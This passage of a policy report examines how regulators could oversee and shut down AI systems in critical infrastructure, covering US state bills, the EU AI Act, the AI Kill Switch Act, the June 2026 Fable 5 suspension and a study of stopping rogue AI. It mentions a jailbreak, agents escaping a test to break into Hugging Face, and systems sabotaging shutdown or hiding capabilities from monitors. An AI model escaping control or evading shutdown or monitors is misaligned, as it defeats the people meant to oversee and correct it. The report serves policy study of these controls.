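4. Build in oversight and fail-safes. Operators should list every AI component, log what goes in and out of it, and plan for its failure.

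The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without human involvement. They are most cautious about AI that acts directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. If an AI is changing the control logic, they want a person to have to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. A water utility might let an agent adjust pump speeds freely but require an operator's approval once a tank passes 7 metres. The operator could still approve everything out of habit. The agencies recognise that staff may come to rely too much on AI, and mainly recommend training and clear procedures.

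The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. That reason is weaker than it was, since models have improved a good deal since 2025. But the agencies also list problems that more accurate answers would not solve. An attacker can hide instructions in text that the model reads (prompt injection), and an auditor may be unable to trace why a model made a decision.

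The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace it. The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection back in, so an AI agent can recommend opening a valve but can't open it.

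Some equipment now comes with AI built in, so the agencies suggest that operators negotiate a contractual right to turn AI features off and ask whether the product works without a constant link to the supplier's cloud. A supplier should also tell its customers if it discovers that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

A utility that followed all of this guidance would have good internal controls, but no outside body checks whether operators follow it, and ignoring it carries no penalty. The agencies also acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that plants require. A regulator could still turn much of the guidance into licence conditions.

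### Montana's shutdown requirement

Montana nearly made a fallback compulsory for infrastructure controlled by AI. As introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) was mainly meant to protect people's right to own and use computers from government restrictions, but it also had a "shutdown" section covering infrastructure that an AI system controls wholly or partly. This section required the "deployer", the organisation using the AI, to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The deployer also needed a fallback that would keep the facility running without the AI, and had to review and test its plan every year.

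The final act, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), contains none of these duties. It requires deployers to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. Deployers can write the policy after the AI is running, and the act sets no deadline. The Montana Legislature's copy of the amendment shows that Senator Daniel Zolnikov, who introduced the bill, requested the change.

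The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The duty now in force, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), is only to write the policy. Montana does not require an off switch, although the tracker still listed the bill in January 2026 under a title about "requiring shutdowns". The section also cites "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

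Legislators also narrowed which AI systems the section covers. The original version applied to any machine-learning system in control of a facility. The final act covers only systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which it doesn't define. It excludes tools that answer questions or make recommendations in ordinary language if their terms of use forbid unlawful content. A language model that advises the control room would probably be exempt, even if the operators always followed its suggestions.

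A less visible change may matter more in the long run. The act allows the state and local governments to restrict computing only where necessary for a "compelling government interest". The original draft listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest, but the final version lists the existence of a risk management policy instead. The list isn't exhaustive, so a Montana agency could still argue for a shutdown rule, but it would have to show that the ability to shut down this infrastructure is a compelling interest, which the original draft would have established in law.

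### Virginia's annual statement

The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026), offered that January, is similar to Montana's approach. It would add some outside checking but would not restore the off-switch requirement.

| | Montana, as introduced | Montana, as enacted | Virginia, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any machine learning that controls a facility | AI behind a "consequential decision" | AI that controls a facility without a person overseeing it at the time |
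| Must the deployer be able to disable the AI? | Yes | No | No |
| Must it have a fallback? | Yes | No | No |
| Risk management policy | Yearly review and test | No review or test | Yearly review, and the deployer must follow it |
| Outside check | None | None | Signed yearly statement to a state official |
| Penalty in the text | None | None | Up to $10,000 for a missing or false statement |

Under the Virginia bill, a company officer would certify each year that the company has a policy and follows it. The state would publish a register of these statements, so the public could find out which facilities run on AI. But the official who receives a statement would not have to inspect anything, and the $10,000 fine would apply to a missing or false statement, not to a poor policy. That fine is 0.2 per cent of the $5 million a year that the AI dispatcher in the earlier example saved its owner.

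The bill would also exempt deployers with a proper policy from damages under state law when their AI fails, unless they were grossly negligent or acted wilfully. People could still sue over injuries and deaths, but a business that lost a week's trade in a blackout generally could not. This would weaken one of the few incentives for a utility to consider its customers' losses as well as its own. Towns could not add requirements or insist on approving an AI system before a company switches it on.

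A company could also avoid the duty altogether by having someone watch the AI, since the bill covers only AI that runs without human oversight at the time. The definition doesn't require that person to understand the system or have the authority to stop it.

### The EU's test for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act is binding law in every member state, and its main duties concern "high-risk" AI. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, bears most of these duties, and the deployer bears some. In infrastructure, AI is high-risk if it is intended as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

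EU lawmakers redefined "safety component" in July 2026, in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure may endanger them. AI used only for things like convenience or better performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

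The Danish pump controller described earlier is meant to save electricity, and that purpose doesn't make it a safety component. But it might qualify by the second route, because of what happens when it fails, if a bad schedule could leave a hospital without water.

The European Commission's draft guidelines focus on whether a system protects anything directly. *Critical Infrastructure*, the Commission's page of examples from the draft, lists an AI pressure sensor in a water network and a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. A system that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk, because other equipment handles safety. A system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes is not high-risk either, because its link to the harm isn't direct, although the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability and then the electricity supply.

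The draft also limits the rule to deployers that their government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate EU law, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The same AI could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one. The Commission's consultation closed in June, before lawmakers adopted the new definition, so the final guidelines may have to give more weight to the consequences of failure.

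Unbounded AI fits this scheme badly. A test of intended purpose works for a pressure sensor, which has one purpose. But a utility might buy a general agent for office work and later let it schedule pumps, and the agent might then start changing tank limits on its own. If a utility turns a general system into a high-risk one, the act gives the utility a provider's duties. The original developer normally has to supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A small utility could then have to prove the safety of a model it can't examine.

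### The EU's stop button and incident reports

High-risk systems must allow effective human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider has to build the system so that the people in charge of it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that they may come to trust it too readily;
- ignore, override or reverse what it produces;
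- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Most of this is technical control. A separate duty requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, which covers part of institutional control. A grid needs continuous control to stay safe, so a stop button that only switched off the AI would not meet the "safe state" requirement. The provider would have to arrange for something else to take over.

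Outside checks before AI goes into use are weak. For most high-risk uses, including infrastructure, providers assess their own systems. The European Parliament and Council note that only biometric systems in this group, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, can step in afterwards, and member states set penalties that may include fines.

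The provider must also report serious incidents to these authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows 15 days in most cases, 10 days after a death, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has 7 days to take measures, which under EU product law can include removing a product from the market. Up to nine days could therefore pass between the provider or deployer noticing such a disruption and the authority acting. The reporting duty could protect other towns that use the same AI, but it would rarely help the town where the incident first happened.

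The two-day limit may not apply to many failures. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has criticised the definition of a serious incident as vague. A provider could argue that a two-day blackout, though serious, was not irreversible because the power came back.

According to Latham & Watkins's summary of the Commission's draft guidance on incidents, infrastructure companies that already report under equivalent rules, such as the EU's cybersecurity directive, would use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights. This spares operators from reporting the same blackout twice. But if the same AI system failed once in each of five countries, the reports could go to five cybersecurity agencies, none of which is looking for a shared fault in an AI model.

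### When the EU duties begin

None of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to infrastructure AI yet. The Digital Omnibus moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not delay the chapter on incident reports, but that chapter covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start in December 2027. The reporting duty therefore probably has little practical effect before then.

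If a provider puts a type of AI system on the market before the start date, the duties don't apply to that type until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that this exemption also covers later units of the same type. A private water company could therefore buy a system in 2031 and have no duties under these rules if the provider sold the first unit in November 2027 and the design hasn't changed significantly since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

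An agent might lose this exemption sooner than a simple controller, because developers often replace its underlying model and a new model may count as a significant change to the design. The rules would then apply to the least predictable systems first. If a new model doesn't count, a company could keep the exemption for a system that behaves quite differently from the one originally exempted.

### Nuclear power and aviation

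Some of the strictest limits on AI come from rules that regulators wrote without AI in mind. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long allowed only licensed operators to handle a power reactor's controls. Anyone who uses other equipment that could affect the reactor's power needs an operator's knowledge and consent. Licences go to people who have passed an examination, so an AI agent can't hold one. The NRC keeps inspectors at the plants and can fine the owner or order a shutdown.

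This rule specifies who may act, so it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the AI. But it allows AI to advise the operator, so it doesn't prevent advice from turning into decisions. The rule may also change, because a presidential order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations.

The EU has kept aviation largely outside the AI Act and works through existing aviation law instead. Since 27 July 2026, *Article 108* of the act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has required the Commission to take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. The July amendments extended this duty to further parts of aviation law. The duty binds only the Commission, so airlines and aircraft manufacturers will have new duties only once the Commission has written the rules.

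Aviation authorities already certify aircraft and can ground them, so experienced inspectors with strong powers would enforce a new AI requirement. Such authorities can still fail when they don't understand the software, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It treats AI in energy supply, drinking water, nuclear safety and other fields as "high-impact" if it could significantly affect people's lives or safety. Companies that supply such AI, or services based on it, must manage its risks, arrange for people to supervise it, and keep records of these measures. The science ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation.

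A company that ignores an order to make a correction faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government said it would hold back on fines for at least the first year. The power to order a correction is a real outside control, but the fine is very small for a large utility or AI developer.

In the same month, Singapore took a different approach by publishing guidance specifically on AI agents. The guidance is for organisations that deploy agents themselves, and it doesn't cover cases where agents run by several public bodies affect one another, as might happen if a road authority, a power company and an ambulance service all ran agents in the same district.

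### Electricity in the United States

American power companies have had binding reliability rules for years. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) administers mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces them. According to a legal summary on Mondaq (2026), three of NERC's security standards are especially relevant to AI that interacts with operational technology:

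| Standard | Subject | What it could mean for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-005 | Electronic security perimeters | The company controls how the agent connects to grid equipment |
| CIP-007 | System security management | The company has to secure the computers that the agent runs on |
| CIP-010 | Configuration changes | The company has to manage changes to the system, such as a new model |

These rules could slow an agent down considerably. A company may struggle to comply if its supplier updates the model often, or if the agent works with little human supervision. The slowdown is partly good for safety, because someone has to look at each change before it reaches the grid. But the standards are mainly about security, so if an agent has permission to adjust a power plant and adjusts it badly, the company may not have broken any of the three standards.

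An AI agent could break a reliability standard even though no standard mentions AI agents. It is unclear whether FERC and NERC would treat an AI's mistake the same way as a human's. When they set penalties, they consider whether managers were involved, whether the company reported the violation itself, and whether it had a compliance programme. Companies can face penalties for unintentional violations, so they have a reason to supervise an agent.

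State utility commissions regulate much of what happens closer to customers. As of August 2026, none had issued formal guidance on the AI that utilities use in their operations, and only Arizona's had opened an inquiry. The Arizona commission asked electricity, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October.

The most recent US federal step, an executive order of June 2026, directed agencies to strengthen infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to share AI tools for cyber defence. This may help a utility resist attackers who use AI, but it doesn't fill the gap because the order barely covers the utility's own AI. Researchers have proposed more detailed schemes, such as AAIGF-E, a framework of 111 controls published in the journal *Smart Cities*, but academic frameworks are not legally binding.

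### Flexible guidance or binding rules

Laws and guidance written for AI tend to have weak enforcement or take effect late, and the regimes with the most experienced enforcers have the fewest rules about AI.

| Regime | Who has the duty | Who checks | After a breach | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | Voluntary |
| Montana's act | Deployers of "critical" AI | Nobody named | No penalty in the act | In force |
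| EU AI Act, infrastructure | Providers and deployers | National authorities, mostly afterwards | Penalties, possible removal from the market | Starts December 2027 |
| South Korea's act | Suppliers of high-impact AI | Science ministry | Order to correct, then a small fine | In force, with fines on hold at first |
| US nuclear rules | Reactor owners | NRC inspectors | Fines or shutdown | In force for decades, now under revision |
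| US grid standards | Companies on the high-voltage grid | NERC and FERC | Penalties | In force, not specific to AI |

Operators have good arguments for flexibility. Each kind of infrastructure fails differently, and a rule that suits a water tank could cause a blackout on a grid. Even Montana's original draft would have required deployers to consider what a full shutdown would disrupt. Detailed rules also go out of date, and a company might delay a model update that fixes a known fault because the paperwork takes months. The EU's experience supports part of this case. Its lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready and compliance was more burdensome than they expected. Different rules in every state or town would add to the cost, which is the stated reason in Virginia's bill for overriding local rules.

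The main argument for binding rules is that advice doesn't change what a company gains or loses. If guidance had recommended the fallback in the dispatcher example, the utility would still have had no reason to pay for it. Companies also can't deal with shared risks alone. Cornell Policy Review's *Unified by Design* warns that an attacker with one stolen credential could set off a chain of disruptions on a grid with AI agents, faster than people can react. It argues that utilities need common oversight and security standards to defend against this.

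The case for binding rules is stronger where customers bear most of the loss. Lawmakers can specify the result and let operators choose the technology. For example, a law could require a water utility to run for 24 hours without its AI once a year, with an inspector present. One utility might use manual pumps and another an older control program. The rule would not go out of date when the AI changed, and each test would provide evidence of whether the fallback works, which a written policy can't do.

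Staff need time to practise for such a test, and switching off the AI could cause an accident, so a utility would want to run the test when demand is low. But a test on a quiet night gives little evidence of how the fallback would work in a heatwave, when the utility would need it most. An inspector could start with quiet nights and require harder tests as the staff improve. Montana's original draft already included a yearly test and let the operator choose the fallback, but it didn't require anyone outside the company to see the result.

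## Whether authorities could stop an AI system in an emergency

Most duties in these laws concern what a company must prepare, record or report, but in an emergency someone has to stop a running system within hours. The US government stopped two AI models on a single evening in June 2026, though conditions made this unusually easy.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 was a public version of a more restricted model, Mythos 5, with safeguards to keep ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's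 own foreign employees. The Commerce Department based it on export controls, which restrict what technology may go to other countries or their citizens.

The order didn't require Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

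The department gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reported it, according to a Reuters story by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws without it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Commerce Secretary reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, which included working with the government on protocols for future models.

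So a government can halt a commercial AI service within hours if users reach the model through its developer, and the developer has a working off switch and obeys. In this episode, officials did not have to find any hardware or persuade a judge. It gives little evidence about what would happen if a developer refused or couldn't stop its own model.

The legal position also remains unclear. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the export rules do not easily fit this purpose. Shortly before the order, Just Security had argued that the government could not require permits for AI models without a law authorizing them, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same evening, before a court could have ruled on it.

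Some observers suspected a political motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after a dispute over military contracts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds, and said outsiders could hardly tell whether safety was the reason. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

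Most users probably lost little. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Forrester's *Total Recall* notes that most companies had not yet built it into their products. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running and could serve as fallbacks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies already using Fable 5 in their products might face interruptions, even if all their staff were American. The loss was more serious for the roughly 200 vetted organisations in Anthropic's Mythos programme. According to Cyber Security News, defenders of critical infrastructure went without Anthropic's most advanced tools for detecting threats and finding vulnerabilities.

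Forrester expects that the next suspension may come later in a model's life, when more depends on it. A utility that had spent two years building its control room around a model would be much worse off than a company three days into a trial. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is already becoming integral to the core functions of US infrastructure, faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

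### Six steps, from monitoring to the power supply

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, examines the harder case in which a system has escaped the control of the company using it. The study covers only US authorities and the sites where frontier models run for users. These sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the ones where developers train models, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The study leaves out international cooperation and controls inside the models. It also assumes that the system can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. If it could, cutting its power would be unlikely to work.

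Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to a highly capable AI system fast enough in an emergency. They treat a power cut as the last of six steps because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Human obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | Nobody is watching closely enough |
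| 2. Disconnect the system from networks and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | Nobody has a complete list of its accounts |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on servers that the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or doesn't respond |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and shared data centres | Many companies have to act, under legal powers that are untested or fit badly |
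| 6. Disconnect the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | The site has backup power |

The June withdrawal took place at the third step, which developers are now trying to speed up. OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" after its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies are combining several defences because a powerful system runs on many computers and can't be shut off from one place. OpenAI's procedures would be an internal control, since the company decides which issues are severe.

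In the study's main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to stop the adapted agent.

Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system in a building that officials can identify. Officials would have to follow the law in this case, but in a catastrophe they might ignore legal obstacles. The options for a catastrophe are also far more destructive. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examined options including a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A pulse strong enough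 to disable data centres could also damage the grids and hospitals that officials were trying to protect.

### Why courts come before power lines

If the companies involved don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues expect going to court to be the realistic option. A judge could order a data centre operator to switch the machines off. Because the operator controls the building, that order could cover the generators as well as the grid connection, which is all that an order to the electricity utility would cover.

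This route is slow because officials have to find the right building, identify its operator, gather evidence and persuade a judge while the system keeps running. If this took two days, officials could still limit the damage from an agent that spreads over several weeks, but they could not stop a water tank from emptying in four hours.

The study calls grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop", largely because of backup power. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. In July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in Ashburn, Virginia, led data centres to switch to emergency power, and demand on the grid fell by more than 3 gigawatts almost instantly (pv magazine, *Flexing their intelligence*, 2026).

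Officials even make use of this independence. In the same month, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on backup generators during a heatwave, which left more electricity for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The same generators would also keep a dangerous AI system running after officials cut its power. To stop the generators, officials would then need the operator's cooperation or a court order, which they had tried to avoid needing by cutting the power.

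Cutting the power can also harm bystanders. In a shared data centre, every other tenant, perhaps including a hospital, would lose its grid supply too. And disconnecting many large sites at once would disturb the grid.

Before authorities can stop an AI system in an emergency, someone has to decide that there is one. Colgan and colleagues warn that people may take too long to agree that they have lost control of a system. They use the definition of loss of control from the 2025 RAND report by Somani and colleagues, which refers to inadequate oversight and potentially catastrophic consequences. Reasonable people can disagree about when oversight is no longer adequate. If an agent ignores an instruction, a utility's engineers might call it a loss of control, while the developer calls it a software bug.

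The RAND report is about preparing for such emergencies, and a government can prepare for the decision to declare a loss of control. It could settle in advance who makes that decision, what evidence is enough, and who at the developer and the data centre must answer the phone at night. A false alarm would still be possible, but officials would not spend the first hours arguing over who should decide.

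### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would settle part of this. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also known as H.R. 9917, on 23 July. It would cover a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a system that incorporates one.
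- It offers that AI to others.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from that AI in the previous year.

The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. A hospital or water utility that only uses AI would not qualify. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, reads the bill as aimed at frontier developers and the first companies that build systems on their models.

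Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down completely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. There are four kinds:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
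- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last kind is very broad because it doesn't require any harm. The bill's examples include disobeying an instruction in critical infrastructure and changing operating rules without permission. If an agent changed a tank limit because it looked like a typo, that could qualify, although it would fall well short of RAND's definition.

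The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and decide whether an incident had occurred. The Secretary could then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify this and report to Congress. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day, about a thousand times the maximum fine for ignoring a correction order under South Korea's act.

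A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives these rights only to the company, so a hospital that depended on the model could not use them.

The bill also sets out a graduated response to evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow a model down, limit its users or computing power, disable one capability, suspend it, or shut it down. It might also switch an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. This last measure is the most useful for infrastructure, and the June withdrawal showed it can be practical, since Anthropic's older models kept working. However, an earlier version might have the same fault, and the bill doesn't specify who would provide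 or pay for a separate backup.

The department would have to consider requiring this graduated response, but could decide not to. It would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Both duties apply when the department writes its general rules, but the part of the bill on emergency orders doesn't repeat them. That part requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, but doesn't expressly require the Secretary to weigh how a shutdown would affect hospitals. Congress could fix this by also requiring the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when issuing emergency orders.

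The bill is not law, and in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, its sponsors would have to start again in the next Congress, where Lieu will be in the leadership of a Democratic majority, which should help. But the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support for kill switches in both parties but calls the timing of any law uncertain.

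### Supporters and critics of a federal off switch

The sponsors of the kill switch bill argue mainly that no law currently requires developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. Their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), adds that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares the bill to brakes on a car and expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets.

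The sponsors are right that a law with a named decision-maker, a list of incidents and a right of appeal would be better than improvising with export rules. But the bill fits neither of the two events they cite to justify it. The Hugging Face break-in began during an internal OpenAI evaluation of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. A lawyer could argue that the testing ended when the agents left the test environment, but the text doesn't settle this. The jailbreak that led to the June order caused none of the harms the bill lists. An official could call it a covered incident only by treating a user's goal as one the developer didn't intend.

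That much room for interpretation worries people who fear abuse. In an earlier piece about government review of models before release, the James Madison Institute warned that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for a later administration. The warning applies at least as well to a power to shut models down, and the suspicions about the June order make it more than theoretical. The bill's report to Congress and its provision for court challenges would help, but mostly after the service had stopped. Congress could limit the damage from a bad order by making it expire after, say, three days unless a judge renewed it. The bill also leaves the export rules unchanged, so the Commerce Department could still act as it did in June.

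Other critics think the shutdown itself is the danger, a view stated in the title of the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the milder concern that businesses could lose a service they depend on. This is a good argument for requiring fallbacks but a weaker one against having an off switch, because businesses could also lose the service if the model failed or its developer went bankrupt. Bhargava expects some opposition simply because shutdown functions are expensive to build, especially into existing systems.

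The hardest problem for the bill is a model that runs outside its developer's servers. In the Brown study's example, the firm that adapted the model is probably too small to be covered, while the developer may be large enough but can't stop the agent. Openly released models pose the same problem, because anyone can download the weights and run a copy. The bill requires the department to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions. The department could then cover more companies, but that wouldn't give developers control over copies running on other people's computers.

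Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism only partly applies to the Kill Switch Act, which would require a working mechanism and have the government verify that a company had used it. It does hold for copies of a system on other companies' servers.

Customers can close some of the gap themselves. Bhargava says that some companies already ask AI suppliers for shutdown rights in their contracts, because they can't directly shut down software that runs on someone else's machines. A water utility that runs an open model on its own computers can cut the model off without help from the developer or the federal government, provided that somebody on duty has the authority and the pumps have another controller.

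Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, and the article sets no deadline in hours or days. This power is therefore better suited to removing a dangerous model from sale than to an emergency such as an AI agent changing chlorine doses at a water treatment plant.

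### Stopping an AI that runs hospital logistics

Suppose an AI assigns beds, orders drugs and schedules operating theatres for a group of hospitals. Staff notice drug orders that look wrong, and officials decide to take the AI out of service. They could stop it at once, with no fallback, or shut it down in stages over six hours. In a staged shutdown, staff would print the current bed and drug lists, take over the AI's tasks one at a time, and then switch it off.

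All the figures here are invented. If the AI stops at once, nobody knows which beds are free or which drugs are on their way, and 120 urgent treatments are late. A step-down delays only 20, but the AI keeps some of its permissions for six hours. Suppose a faulty AI harms h patients an hour with all its permissions, and p is the chance that it really is faulty. If staff withdraw the permissions evenly, it has half of them on average, so it harms about 3 × h patients over the six hours. Counting a late treatment and a harmed patient as equally bad gives:

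expected harm from stopping at once = 120

expected harm from stepping down = 20 + 3 × p × h

Stepping down is better as long as p × h is less than about 33.

| Situation | p | h | Stop at once | Step down | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional errors, no fallback | 1 | 10 | 120 | 50 | Step down |
| Frequent errors, no fallback | 1 | 50 | 120 | 170 | Stop at once |
| Frequent errors suspected, no fallback | 0.5 | 50 | 120 | 95 | Step down |
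| Occasional errors, working fallback | 1 | 10 | 15 | 40 | Stop at once |

In the last row, a working fallback cuts late treatments to 15 for an immediate stop and 10 for a step-down. Without a fallback, officials should gradually step down an AI that harms 10 patients an hour, even if they are certain it is faulty. With a fallback, they should stop it immediately once the chance of a fault exceeds about 17 per cent. A fallback therefore lets them act on much weaker evidence, as expected from the dependence argument.

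Officials can withdraw some of the AI's permissions and leave others in place. Suppose nearly all the harm in the second row comes from drug orders, and pharmacists can take those over within ten minutes, but doing so makes 30 more treatments late. The AI would harm about 8 patients in those ten minutes, and the total would be 20 + 30 + 8 = 58, far lower than for either option in the table. This works only if the hospital's own software can block the AI's orders. If staff can only instruct the AI to stop ordering, they have to assume that a faulty one might continue.

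The answer also depends on how serious the harms are. A wrong dose may cause irreversible harm, while a delay in getting a bed usually doesn't. If one harmed patient counts as much as three late treatments, stepping down in the first row scores 110 instead of 50 and is only slightly better than an immediate stop.

An order under the Kill Switch Act would go to the developer, so it could affect every hospital that uses the model. If forty hospital groups stopped using it on the same evening and could not get help from neighbouring hospitals, each group might have more than 120 late treatments. A graduated order could shut off the AI at one group after another, starting with those that have a working fallback. The other groups would keep using a faulty AI for longer, so this makes sense only if its errors are rare or staff can block the dangerous ones.

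No single party knows all these facts. The hospitals can estimate how many treatments would be late, and the developer is better placed to judge whether the fault is real and how often it occurs. The Secretary of Homeland Security would start without this information, and the bill provides for telling users about an order but not for consulting them first. Hospitals could file in advance which tasks the AI performs, how long staff need to take over each one, and which permissions they can remove separately. The estimated takeover times would be of little use unless staff had practised working without the AI.

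## Experiments and simulations of oversight

In the hospital example, the shutdown could begin only because staff noticed that the drug orders looked wrong. Researchers have tested whether people or other AI systems catch such mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks and computer models, and much of it is discouraging.

### What an overseer needs

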